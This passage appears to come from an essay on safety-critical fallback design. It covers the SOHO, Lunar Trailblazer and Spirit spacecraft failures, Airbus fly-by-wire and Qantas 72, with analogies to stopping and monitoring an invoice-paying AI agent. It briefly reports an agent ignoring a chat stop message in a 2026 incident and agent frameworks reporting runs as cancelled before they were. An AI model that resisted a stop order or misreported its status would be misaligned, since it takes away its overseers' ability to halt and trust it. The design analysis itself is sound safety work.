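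The operators had time for all of this. The emergency mode could keep the spacecraft safe for at least 48 hours, but they began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. NASA/ESA attributes some of this haste to a "false sense of confidence" from an incident that March, when a similar shortcut triggered a second emergency but did no lasting harm. The team was also eager to return to a crowded science schedule.

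Unlike Lewis's, SOHO's emergency mode was sound as designed, and it had worked before. But those successes were little evidence of how it would perform once a script had changed something it relied on. Parts that serve only a fallback are especially exposed to this kind of change because they look idle. SOHO's team stopped gyro A to save wear. A company might similarly have a script that deletes unused logins, and it could delete the one that the emergency stop needs, which nobody has used because there has been no emergency. The owner of a stop function therefore needs to retest it after changes elsewhere and, between tests, to check that everything it depends on is available.

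### How SOHO came back

SOHO's operators had more time than the Lewis crew. The craft was about 1.5 million km from Earth, near a point where the Sun's and Earth's gravity let it keep pace with the Earth, and it would stay in roughly the right region until November. Its spin axis kept a nearly fixed direction in space as it travelled around the Sun, so its panels would gradually turn back into the light, a lucky outcome that no designer had planned.

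The team kept sending commands for at least 12 hours a day. According to Vandenbussche, the first firm evidence of SOHO's position came on 23 July, when the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a radar signal towards it and a NASA antenna in California picked up the echo. The echo showed that the craft was where the team expected it and turning about once a minute. On 3 August ground stations detected SOHO's radio carrier in bursts of two to ten seconds.

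Getting telemetry took five more days. The batteries were too low to keep the charger on, so the team spent ten hours repeating the command to switch it on. They then had to thaw the hydrazine fuel. Heating the tank alone took 275 hours, with pauses to recharge the batteries.

On 16 September, controllers slowed SOHO's spin with the thrusters and then deliberately triggered the emergency mode, this time without roll control. The mode turned the craft to face the Sun, and controllers corrected the remaining roll by direct command. SOHO returned to normal operation on 25 September. Two of its three gyros no longer worked, possibly because the cold or the long outage had damaged them.

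The last gyro failed in December. Engineers in Europe then wrote software to control the craft without gyros, which removed the dependency that had caused the loss. SOHO has flown that way since February 1999 and was still sending data daily in December 2025, according to ESA's *Sun-watcher SOHO celebrates thirty years* (2025).

The recovery also revealed that three of the four regulators that let the batteries power the spacecraft had switched themselves off between January 1997 and May 1998 without anyone noticing. The solar panels had been supplying enough power, so daily operations were unaffected. NASA/ESA found no evidence that the fault contributed to the loss of control, but it may have shortened the final minutes of telemetry.

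### Lunar Trailblazer: fixes that did not survive a restart

On 26 February 2025 NASA launched Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million probe meant to map water on the Moon. Controllers lost contact the next day, and the mission ended on 31 July, according to JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* (2025). NASA's official explanation is in the *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025), which it released after a freedom-of-information request.

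The safe mode contained a sign error in a fixed value for pointing the solar panels. The error turned them 180 degrees away from the Sun, Michigan Public reports. The software's limit for detecting excess voltage was also too low, which made the problem worse by tripping the protection when nothing was wrong. A specialist had corrected the limit before launch, but the correction never reached the software.

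The operators corrected the pointing error in the running system, but not in the permanent memory from which the craft restarted. Each reset turned the panels away from the Sun again, and the false voltage alarms set off several of these resets. Restarting from a trusted stored copy is a good defence against corrupted working memory, but here it replaced the corrected version with the faulty one. The same could happen to an agent whose owner corrects a dangerous instruction in the conversation but leaves it in the configuration file, because the agent would load the instruction again when the harness restarts it with an empty context window.

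Two of the probe's protections also interfered with each other. The voltage response was supposed to stop the safe-mode sequence before acting, but the flight software could not handle its abort command, so both protections sent commands to the panels. NASA's board criticised the design for letting two systems control safing in parallel.

The radio then came back from resets in the wrong configuration. For four hours the operators could see its carrier signal but could neither receive telemetry nor send commands. They had already prepared commands to turn the panels, as well as files to correct the safe mode and the voltage limits. On the third attempt the radio started correctly, but the battery ran out within five minutes. The board judged that the team could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time.

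A full test of the panels with the final flight software should have caught the sign error, but the project never ran one. Engineers had noticed during a simpler test that the two panels rotated in opposite directions, but they closed the issue with a note that the software accounted for it. Just before the probe left for the launch site, they loaded a new safe-mode configuration and ran a shortened test. By then the panels could no longer move.

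## The Spirit rover, 2004: a shutdown command that needed the broken part

Restarting Lunar Trailblazer brought back an error that its operators had already corrected. Two decades earlier, NASA's Spirit rover had a fault that came back with every restart and also kept the rover from shutting down.

Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004. It ran on solar panels and two rechargeable batteries, and to save power it was meant to switch off most of its electronics every afternoon. Trouble began on 21 January, Sol 18 (a sol is a Martian day). *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, traces it to a flaw in the software that managed the rover's files. At JPL, Reeves was the rover's software architect and Neilson led its fault protection.

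### How deleted files used up the memory

Spirit stored its data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Each time the computer started, a commercial file-system library built a map of those files in RAM, the computer's working memory. Deleting a file freed its space in flash but left its entry in the map, so the size of the map depended on the largest number of files each folder had ever held.

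Two wrong settings made this flaw dangerous. The first let the map, which started with 256 kilobytes, take more blocks of that size until the computer's free memory, normally more than four megabytes, was gone. The map should have stayed within a fixed limit. The second made the operating system silently suspend a task (one of the many programs running side by side on the computer) when it requested memory that wasn't available. The request should have failed instead, with the loss of only one file.

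The failure then went round in a loop.

1. A test of a mirror motor created many new files. The map needed more memory, and none was left.
2. The operating system suspended the task that was writing the files.
3. A health monitor, which constantly looked for suspended tasks, found this one and restarted the computer.
4. The software rebuilt the map from flash and used up the memory again. The next attempt to create a file suspended the task again.

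The health monitor worked as designed. A restart clears working memory, but the cause of this fault was in flash memory. The computer also switched between stored copies of its software at each restart, which would have helped if one copy had been damaged. But every copy read the same files and hit the same problem.

Some developers had known the map could grow. They planned to measure its growth during testing and then choose the final settings, but the project had only three years from concept to launch and they never finished. Data from one rehearsal showed free memory shrinking, but nobody looked at it until after the failure. Spirit had also been sending the amount of free memory to Earth, in a format that the usual analysis tools didn't read. Only a few people on the software team knew this data existed.

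### The lock that blocked the shutdown

If two tasks change a file system at the same moment, they can corrupt it. Programmers prevent this with a lock that only one task can hold at a time. Any other task that needs the file system has to wait until the lock is released. On Spirit, the memory ran out while a task was holding the lock. The operating system suspended that task without releasing the lock, so every other task that needed the file system was stuck until the next restart.

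The shutdown routine was one of these. It had to stop file system activity before cutting the power, which required the lock. The routine had no time limit on its wait and no instruction to proceed without the lock, so the processor stayed on.

Spirit had three ways to start a shutdown: its own daily schedule, a command from Earth and an automatic response to low power. All three failed because they ran the same routine, and a fourth way of starting it would have failed too.

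The command from Earth appeared to work. When controllers sent it on Sol 20, Spirit ended its radio session and the signal disappeared at the predicted time. Fifty minutes later they asked for a "beep", a short radio tone that a sleeping rover could not send, and Spirit sent it. In Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004), mission manager Jennifer Trosper describes several rounds of this test with the same result. The lost signal showed only that the first part of the shutdown had run. The agent frameworks that Khan tested could likewise report a run as cancelled before it was.

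The lock also cut off much of the monitoring. The task that read stored data for transmission was waiting for the file system, so the rover did not send the records that could have explained the fault. The task that packaged new data was stuck too. In one session the radio sent the same frame of data 11 times because it had received no newer one.

### From Sol 18 to Sol 33

| Sol | Events |
|---|---|
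| 18 | The computer restarts three times. Controllers first blame bad weather at the ground station in Australia. Two beeps arrive, but no data. |
| 19 | The continuous loop of restarts probably begins. An orbiter hears Spirit's radio for 2 minutes and 20 seconds, with no valid data. |
| 20 | The first useful telemetry reveals the restarts. Spirit fails to shut down on command. |
| 21 | The batteries run down before dawn and hardware cuts the power. Later that day, controllers get the software to start without flash memory, and Spirit shuts down on command. |
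| 22–26 | Controllers repeat the workaround every morning while they look for the cause. On Sol 25 they regain the use of the main antenna. |
| 27 | They delete old files left over from the flight to Mars, along with their folders, and Spirit starts normally. |
| 32 | They erase the flash memory piece by piece, checking the stored software after each piece, and rebuild the file system. |
| 33 | Normal science resumes. |

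Deleting the folders on Sol 27 mattered because it removed the entries that remain when only the files are deleted.

### What still worked, and what it cost

Spirit survived because several functions did not need the file system.

If the software found a severe error while starting up, it waited before restarting. The wait was 15 minutes the first time, 15 the second and an hour the third, and then the pattern repeated. During each wait, the rover could still receive commands and communicate with Earth. Without the delays, the computer might have restarted too quickly for anyone to reach it.

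The waits gave controllers on Earth little time to communicate with the rover. A 30-minute radio session could finish only during the hour-long wait, and the session that finally revealed the restarts happened to take place during one of those. Some commands were lost because the computer restarted while they were arriving. The loop also kept the electronics running when they should have been shut down. JPL's *Rover Team Readies for Second Landing While Trying to Mend Spirit* (2004) reports that by 23 January the computer had restarted more than 60 times in three days.

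Spirit sent beeps, which were bare carrier tones, through an antenna that did not need pointing. On Sol 18, beeps got through when full sessions failed, partly because the software wrote a summary file for every full session but not for beeps.

A beep showed little more than that the rover was awake and had received the command, so controllers varied how they sent it to learn more. On Sol 19, Spirit responded to a request sent at 7.8125 bits per second, a rate its software selected only after certain serious faults. That response narrowed the possible causes to four before any useful data had arrived.

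*Battery Control Boards for Li-Ion Batteries on Mars Exploration Rovers* (Ewell, Ratnakumar and colleagues, 2004) describes a separate control board for each battery, which kept working even when the main computer was off. A board stopped its battery from discharging if any cell stayed below 2.9 volts for three one-second readings. Early on Sol 21, this protection disconnected the batteries and finally turned the electronics off. The stuck software could not block the voltage reading or the switch that the protection needed.

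The boards cut the power only when the batteries had almost run out. In JPL's release of 23 January, the project manager, Peter Theisinger, said the team could sustain the rover's condition "for an indefinite amount of time". The batteries ran down that night, but they recovered well from what Ewell and colleagues call a "fairly deep discharge". The power cut also turned off the radio receiver, so nobody could command Spirit until sunlight on its panels woke it at 8:57 local time. Losing the command link was tolerable because the rover could restore it without help.

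**A command decoded in hardware.** Spirit's software handled most of its commands, but electronic circuits decoded a few without it. One of these commands set bits in a register, a small memory that the software checked each time it started. If the bits were set, the software did not use the flash memory and instead created an empty file system in RAM under the same name, so the other programs ran as usual. The team called this "crippled mode".

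Controllers sent the command repeatedly on the morning of Sol 21 and then restarted the computer. With no old files to map, it had enough memory to start properly. *Mars Rover Spirit Upgraded from "Critical" to "Serious"* (Rayl, 2004) reports that the hourly restarts stopped. The shutdown routine could now get the lock it needed. At 12:20 controllers told Spirit to shut down for 24 hours, then asked twice for a beep and heard nothing.

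The register lost its contents whenever the power went off, so controllers had to resend the command each morning after the rover had slept. The substitute file system was a tenth of the size and also lost its files overnight. Crippled mode made the fault harder to diagnose too, because the evidence was in the memory the software now bypassed, and the team had to invent new ways to get at it.

Reeves and Neilson believe that NASA might well have lost the mission without crippled mode, an idea that came from the earlier Mars Pathfinder project. The designers of crippled mode had not foreseen this fault, but controllers could still recover the rover because the mode let them start it without one of its larger and more complicated parts.

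### Repairs, and a similar failure on Curiosity

In April 2004 the team sent new software to Spirit and its twin, Opportunity. The shutdown routine now waited only a limited time for the file system. If the routine still could not finish, the rover's alarm clock, a separate piece of hardware, would cut power to the electronics. After repeated restarts, the computer would enter crippled mode automatically, and controllers could also set that mode in a register that kept its contents overnight. The software also cleared the entries for deleted files at each start.

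The team left the map's memory setting unchanged. Reeves and Neilson say the correct design would have given the map a fixed amount of memory, but nobody knew how the library would behave at that limit, and finding out would have taken long tests while the rovers aged. Controllers instead agreed to stop all science and engineering work if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes. That rule depends on people watching a number they had overlooked before, although the team did raise its priority in the telemetry.

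A similar failure hit the Curiosity rover in 2013. NASA's lessons-learned entry, *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, reports that errors in the flash memory left several tasks stuck, so the main computer could not turn off to let the batteries recharge. Curiosity had a watchdog timer, a countdown that restarts the computer unless something keeps resetting it. The timer never ran out because something kept resetting it even after important tasks had stopped. The rover could have run out of power within three to six days.

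Controllers took 16 hours to bypass the software and switch to the backup computer, again with a hardware command. The backup had the same software and the same kind of flash memory, so they couldn't fully trust it either. Putting a time limit on one lock fixed Spirit's shutdown routine, but a rover could still get stuck awake in other ways. JPL later added a second watchdog that limits how long the computer can stay on. The lessons-learned entry recommends that every spacecraft have a minimum set of hardware commands that can rescue it without the flight software.

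### Checking what a stop command needs

Spirit's case suggests a test for any system that people may need to stop. Designers list everything that has to work between a person giving the order and the machine stopping, and ask whether the running system could block, use up or change each item, by accident or otherwise. They then remove any such item from the stop path, or limit how long the shutdown waits for it and provide a way around it.

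The test would have found the lock if it had been applied to Spirit before launch. The shutdown routine needed the lock, any task using the file system could hold it, and the routine could wait for it indefinitely. The hardware command does better on the test, though it also needed a powered receiver, working decoding circuits and start-up code that read the register. The start-up code was safe to rely on because it read the register before it opened the flash memory, and so before the fault could recur.

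A stop button for the invoice-paying agent might tell the harness to finish the current payment, save a final log and exit. This works only if the bank connection responds, the disk has free space and the harness isn't stuck. An agent that had filled the disk with its own logs could block its own shutdown without intending to. A stop message typed into the chat also requires the model to comply, and an agent failed to do so in the OpenClaw inbox incident of 2026.

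The company could keep the tidy stop as a first attempt and give it, say, 30 seconds. After that, a separate program would kill the harness and any tool processes it had started, and block the agent's access to the bank. The forced stop might leave a payment half recorded for the bookkeeper to sort out, just as Spirit's new time limit carried some risk to its files. As an equivalent of the beep, the bookkeeper also needs to check the bank's own records a few minutes later to see whether payments are still going out.

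## Airbus fly-by-wire: paired computers and stepwise loss of protections

Controllers could leave Spirit switched off for a day while they looked for the fault, but an airliner's flight-control computers have to keep working until it lands. They can endanger the aircraft if they stop sending commands or send a wrong one, such as an order that moves the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose) as far as they will go.

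On the Airbus A310 of the early 1980s, digital computers moved only the flaps, slats and spoilers, and a crew that lost those computers could still fly the aircraft with some extra work. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers control all the surfaces, so at least one computer has to keep running. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Airbus employees Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how the company achieves this with computers that each stop when they detect a fault.

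### Two channels that check each other

Each flight-control computer consists of two smaller computers, a command channel and a monitoring channel. The command channel calculates how far a surface should move and sends the order. The monitoring channel makes its own calculation to check the result. Each channel has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. Their hardware has basically the same design, but their software differs, which makes it less likely that one programming error will affect both.

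In *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) explain what happens when a channel goes wrong.

1. The two channels produce results that differ by more than a set threshold.
2. The difference lasts for a set time, which rules out a brief glitch.
3. The channel that detected the problem opens relays, which cut the computer's connections to the rest of the aircraft.
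4. The signal that marks the computer as healthy stops at the same moment.
5. The standby computer with the next-highest priority takes over almost instantly, with little or no jerk in the control surfaces.

Comparing the channels can show that they disagree but not which one is right, so the whole computer has to stop when they do. This is the self-checking pair that Hodson and colleagues describe, which has high integrity but reduced availability.

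If the threshold is too tight, small sensor errors and timing differences will disconnect healthy computers, but if it is too wide, real errors will reach the control surfaces. Airbus engineers therefore work out how the largest errors the comparison can miss would affect the aircraft's handling and structural loads, and the aircraft has to tolerate those errors. A bookkeeper who sets an alert for payments over 1,000 should likewise work out how much an agent could lose through payments of 999.

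The monitoring channel can also fail without anyone noticing, because it acts only when the command channel goes wrong. Airbus computers test themselves whenever the aircraft powers up, which happens at least once a day. Standby computers stay switched on so that hidden faults show up before a standby computer has to take over.

### Handing over pitch control on the A340-600

Cutting the outputs makes each computer fail-safe, but the aircraft has to be fail-operational. Airbus makes up for the lost availability with "hot spares", computers that are already running and ready to take over. Each computer controls some functions and is on standby for others.

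Traverse and colleagues illustrate this with pitch control on the A340-600. Its computers move the elevators and the horizontal stabiliser, the larger tail surface that sets the aircraft's balance in pitch.

1. The first primary computer, PRIM1, normally has control. It moves both elevators using the "green" hydraulic circuit and the stabiliser using electric motor No. 1.
2. If PRIM1 or one of its actuators (the devices that move the surfaces) fails, PRIM2 takes over. It uses the blue circuit for the left elevator, the yellow circuit for the right one and motor No. 2 for the stabiliser.
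3. If PRIM2 fails too, control passes to SEC1, a secondary computer.
4. Control can then pass between the secondary computers, depending on how many surfaces each can still move.

PRIM2 uses different hydraulics and a different motor, so it can take over even if the fault was in PRIM1's actuators and not in PRIM1 itself.

Any one of the four computers can control the aircraft, and three would be enough to meet the safety target. Airbus fits a fourth so that airlines can take off with one computer out of order. Without it, an airline would have to give up part of its safety margin to keep to its schedule when a computer failed. A company that expects to run its agent while one monitor is down for maintenance could likewise add one more monitor than it needs for safety.

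### One in a billion, and no single failure

For the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, catastrophic failures are those that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires that each such failure be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines "extremely improbable" as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour.

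British regulators derived this number around the time of Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share, which comes to one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate.

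No airline could confirm such a figure from experience. By 2006 the whole Airbus fly-by-wire family had flown about 40 million hours, which is 4% of a billion. Engineers have to calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts, usually assuming that the parts fail independently.

That assumption matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a self-checking pair fell silent on about 2% of flights. If four such pairs failed independently, all four would fall silent on about one flight in six million. But if just 1% of a pair's failures came from a cause that silenced all four at once, the aircraft would lose every computer on about one flight in 5,000. Real failure rates are far lower, but the example shows why adding more identical computers soon stops helping.

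The FAA doesn't accept a low calculated probability of failure as sufficient. A design must also meet the separate ban on single failures, and it can't pass on its calculation if experience shows that the failure does occur. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. Testing every state of a complex system may also be impossible, so manufacturers rely on a strict development process to limit design errors.

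The rule also has a condition for failures that can stay hidden. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the probability that the hidden failure is already present must not exceed one in 1,000. In a simple case, the second failure can then happen no more than about once in a million hours, which gives the combination a probability of about one in a billion per hour.

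Engineers estimate the first probability by multiplying the failure rate by the time between checks. A monitor that fails once in 100,000 hours just meets the limit if someone tests it every 100 hours. An agent's emergency stop can also fail without anyone noticing. If it breaks about once in three years and the company tests it monthly, the chance that it won't work when needed is up to about 3%. Automatic daily tests would reduce this to about 0.1%.

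### Why the secondary computers are simpler

Airbus uses two dissimilar types of computer to reduce the risk of a common-cause failure. On the A320 they are the ELACs (elevator and aileron computers) and the SECs (spoiler and elevator computers). Briere and colleagues report that Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around one family of microprocessors, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around another. The two types also have different functional specifications, which avoids the weakness that Hogan found in separately written programs with a common specification. Each channel has its own software, so the aircraft carries four software packages, although one could do the job.

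The primary computers on later models, like the ELACs, run the elaborate functions, including envelope protection (automatic limits that stop a pilot from stalling, overspeeding or overstressing the aircraft). The secondary computers only have to keep the aircraft under control, so they do less, and their control laws don't have to perform as well or give passengers as smooth a ride. Traverse and colleagues say this makes them more robust, and NASA's guidance keeps Safe Hold simple for similar reasons.

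Traverse and colleagues describe two flights on which dissimilarity helped, because a whole set of similar computers failed together and the aircraft still had secondary computers of a different design. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose and both ELACs stopped working. Flight-control computers are supposed to keep working without ventilation, but one batch of ELACs contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range in its specification. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure in a single component trapped the logic of all three primary computers until a reset cleared it.

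Two incidents can't establish how often this happens, but they are good evidence against relying on similar spares.

Dissimilarity has become harder to achieve as the number of electronics suppliers has fallen. Airbus once let its two design teams choose components independently, but the teams became more likely to choose some of the same ones. They now agree in advance to use different components. A company that chooses the models for its agent and its monitor separately could have the same problem, because products from different sellers may use the same underlying model.

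Briere and colleagues add that Airbus doesn't use dissimilarity to justify lower standards for any of the software. Two carelessly written programs could fail for different reasons on the same flight.

### The control laws, from full protection to mechanical backup

The computers' control laws also step down in stages. In normal law, the pilot uses the sidestick to request a load factor, which is the force on the aircraft in multiples of gravity (g), rather than an elevator position. The computers then move the control surfaces to produce that load factor. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft climbs as hard as it can within limits that include 2.5 g and a nose-up angle of 30 degrees.

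The table shows how the A330 loses these functions in steps, based on *Flight Control Laws*, a page on the aviation safety website SKYbrary. Other models differ in detail.

| Law | Typical triggers | Protections | What the pilot still commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None: the system is working | Limits on load factor, pitch, bank, speed and the angle at which the wing stalls | Load factor and roll, through the computers |
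| Alternate 1 | A fault in one elevator or one air-data unit | Pitch limit lost; a stall warning and a nose-down command replace full stall protection; load-factor and bank limits stay | Roll as in normal law; pitch through a reduced law |
| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air-data or two inertial units; both engines stop | Bank limit also lost, and sometimes the remaining speed and stall functions; load-factor limit stays | Pitch as in alternate 1; the stick moves the roll surfaces directly |
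| Direct | All three primary computers or all three inertial units fail | None | The stick moves the surfaces directly; the pilot trims by hand, without an autopilot |
| Mechanical backup | A temporary loss of all electrical power or all flight-control computers | None | The stabiliser, through the trim system, and the rudder, through the pedals |

The order in which the aircraft loses functions depends on the data each one needs. To prevent a stall, a computer needs reliable measurements of the aircraft's motion through the air. Three air data and inertial reference units (ADIRUs) provide these by measuring speed, altitude, attitude and movement. According to Traverse and colleagues, the pilot has full authority within the protected limits while all three are working. If only one is left, the computers can check it only partly, against independent sources such as an accelerometer. Warnings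 then replace the protections, though the stick still commands load factor. With no ADIRU left, the aircraft goes into direct law, which needs only the stick position and the flap and slat setting.

The aircraft therefore loses automatic limits first and direct human control last, because the limits depend on more equipment. The drawback is that pilots get less help when more of the aircraft has failed. In 2009, for instance, the crew of Air France 447 stalled the aircraft in alternate law and did not recover.

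Pilots also need to know which protections they have lost. The FAA requires an alert whenever the aircraft enters a mode that significantly degrades its normal handling. On Airbus aircraft, the loss of envelope protection triggers an amber caution and a simple sound. Under FAA guidance, the loss of a failure alert is itself a failure, classed as "major" unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. To limit the number of alerts, Airbus's basic rule is to interrupt the crew only if they have to act on a failure or prepare for a possible later one. Maintenance staff receive all the failure information.

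The level below direct law is what a presentation by Traverse (2003) calls the ultimate backup. It is meant to keep the aircraft flying safely while the crew reset the computers or restore electrical power, much as safe mode preserves a spacecraft until controllers can repair it. On the A320, the backup consists of mechanical linkages to the stabiliser and rudder. The A340-600 keeps the linkage to the stabiliser but has a self-contained electrical backup for the rudder, and on the A380 the backup is entirely electrical. Airbus does not rely on the backup for certification, so the rest of the system has to meet the safety target without it.

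Designers of AI agents can't simply copy this order. When an aircraft loses envelope protection, a trained pilot gains freedom, but if an agent lost its spending limits first and kept its access to the bank, the machine would gain freedom. Designers can still copy the way Airbus matches authority to information. If the harness can no longer check the invoices against the company's orders, the agent should lose the power to pay them, while the bookkeeper keeps a way to pay by hand that doesn't depend on the agent.

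### Whether pilots should be able to override the limits

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, also steps down from a normal mode to a secondary mode without envelope protection and then to a direct mode, but it detects errors differently. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) explains that the three primary computers each contain three computing lanes that run the same control laws. If one lane gives a wrong output, the other two exclude it. The computers also compare their commands and use the middle value of the three. With three outputs, the system can discard a wrong one and keep running, whereas an Airbus pair that disagrees has to stop and hand over to another computer.

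The two manufacturers disagree more sharply about the limits themselves. If a 777 pilot tries to bank too steeply, a motor makes the control wheel much harder to turn, but the pilot can overcome it with more force. Bartley calls this "envelope protection" and distinguishes it from "envelope limiting", which prevents the pilot from exceeding the limit. A cockpit switch also lets 777 pilots disconnect the primary computers and select direct mode. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) reports that Airbus had no equivalent single switch.

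Evans presents the case for each approach through John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, and Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association. Airbus limits the aircraft to 2.5 g, but the structure has a 50% safety margin and should withstand about 3.8 g. Rogers wanted pilots to be able to use some of that margin in an emergency, since "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He proposed a sidestick button that would allow an extra half g with each of two presses.

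Supporters of an override pointed to a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that lost control over the Pacific in 1985. After an engine problem, the autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000. The crew pulled about 5 g during the dive, tearing off large parts of the tail, but regained control and landed in San Francisco.

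Lauber replied that an Airbus would not have got into the dive. As its speed fell, the system would have stopped holding altitude and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed up. He conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every situation, but pointed out that most fatal accidents involved loss of control or flying a working aircraft into the ground. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead in an Airbus can pull the stick fully back without judging how hard the aircraft can safely climb. The system finds the best angle, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. Lauber also warned that an extra half g could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one, and said there were no data on which to base training for such a button.

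The 747SP incident doesn't settle the argument. It shows that an aircraft can survive far more than 2.5 g, but Rogers's button would have allowed only 3.5 g. Lauber's account of what an Airbus would have done is plausible but hypothetical. His case is strongest for emergencies that designers have foreseen and that leave pilots no time to judge the limits. An override is easiest to justify when the computers have the wrong information, as on Qantas 72 in 2008, when false sensor data led an Airbus to pitch its nose down.

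Traverse (2026), in *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, lists hard limits on pilots' authority and the use of software in critical functions as the two disruptive features of the A320. Airbus took precautions when introducing the limits, including building on a proven architecture and running early tests with pilots on Concorde in 1978 and an A300 in 1983 and 1985.

For an agent that pays invoices, a hard limit might refuse any payment above 50,000, even if the bookkeeper orders it, while a soft limit might ask the bookkeeper to confirm. The argument for an instant override is weaker here than in a cockpit, because a large payment can usually wait for a second person to approve it. But a delay in stopping the agent could let more payments through, so no limit should prevent or delay the bookkeeper from stopping it. If the spending limit has an override, the agent must not be able to use it,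 and neither should anyone who can email the agent.

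## Qantas 72, Air France 447 and the 2025 A320 recall: failures of layered flight control

An Airbus turns off its protections when the data they depend on become unreliable, and the pilots fly with the functions that remain. This works only if the computers detect the bad data and the pilots can take over at short notice. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, the computers failed to filter out false data, and a protection pushed the nose down in level flight. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the computers detected the bad data and handed control to the crew, who crashed less than five minutes later. After a milder pitch-down on an A320 in 2025, regulators required airlines to return to an earlier version of the flight-control software.

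### Qantas 72: a protection that acted on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72, an A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. At 12:40 local time, one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began mixing brief false readings with correct ones, and it marked the false air data as valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another.

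One of these measurements was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The flight-control computers therefore push the nose down when the angle gets too high. The true angle was about 2 degrees, but the faulty unit intermittently reported 50.6.

To filter out such errors, the computers compared the three units' readings 25 times a second. If one unit's reading differed too much from the middle value for over a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. For their calculations they used the average of units 1 and 2 rather than the middle value, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage and could both be wrong in the same way when the aircraft flew slightly sideways.

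The false readings got through as follows.

1. Unit 1 reported a spike of 50.6 degrees. The computers detected the mismatch and used the last good value, 2.3 degrees, for the next 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. After 1.2 seconds the computers went back to live data. They accepted the first new value without comparing the units or limiting how far the value could jump.
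4. A second spike was present at that moment. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26 degrees, and the computers treated this as the true angle.
5. The second spike ended about 0.4 seconds later. The computers then limited how fast their value could change, so it fell only gradually, and a feature meant to smooth out errors prolonged this one.

In response, the stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and a correction for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6. At 12:42:27 the nose dropped, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. Less than three minutes later, it pitched down again, less severely, and lost another 400 feet.

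In the first pitch-down, almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. Among those whose injuries and seat-belt use the ATSB could establish, 31% of those wearing seat belts were hurt, compared with 93% of those sitting without them.

A larger error would have done less harm, because if the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have dropped to alternate law and switched off the stall protection, leaving only the 6-degree correction.

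### Why both channels agreed

Separate teams had written the software for each computer's command and monitoring channels, but they worked from the same specification, which is the weakness Hogan warned about. Both channels also read the same three ADIRUs. As a result, they computed the same wrong command.

The monitoring channel detected a mismatch, but only once the nose was dropping. Because their clocks were deliberately unsynchronised, the channels sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and briefly calculated different elevator positions. The first primary computer, PRIM1, then stopped controlling the elevators. Control passed to other primary computers that ran the same algorithm on the same data, and PRIM2 commanded the second pitch-down. By then enough computers had registered faults to put the aircraft into alternate law, which would have weakened any further pitch-down.

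Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992 while correcting a different problem found in flight tests. In its safety assessment, Airbus recognised that a false high angle could push the nose down, but missed the pattern of spikes that could cause this. It had also assumed that the algorithm could cope with any fault in a single unit. The ATSB advises designers to test how safety-critical functions handle different inputs in every mode, and particularly in transitions between modes. This flaw was in the transition from the stored value back to live data.

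Qantas 72 was the only such event in 28 million flight hours, a rate low enough to meet the certification target for a "hazardous" failure, one level below catastrophic. The ATSB considers it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft, partly because the designers had restricted the protection near the ground. Below 500 feet, the computers act on a high angle of attack only after it has lasted two seconds, and they would reject a faulty unit after one second.

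An agent's safeguards need similar limits if they can act as well as block actions. Suppose the company's harness tops up the current account from a reserve whenever the bank reports a low balance. If the bank's interface wrongly returns zero several times, the harness could drain the reserve even if the agent and its monitor work as designed. A cap on daily transfers would limit the loss. A safeguard that could only refuse payments would do less damage if it received the same false reading.

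### What the Qantas crew could do

The crew had two minutes between the first spikes and the first pitch-down. The autopilot disconnected almost at once, and stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, although the aircraft was flying normally. The captain saw the speed and altitude fluctuating on his own display, so he used the other instruments.

The crew could have prevented the pitch-down only by switching off the air-data part of unit 1. The unit had reported a fault in its inertial data but not in its air data, so the crew received no message to do this. They had no reason to think the fault could affect the flight controls. After the first pitch-down they followed the instructions on the screen, which included resetting PRIM3, but none of these steps prevented the second. New messages kept arriving faster than the crew could deal with them.

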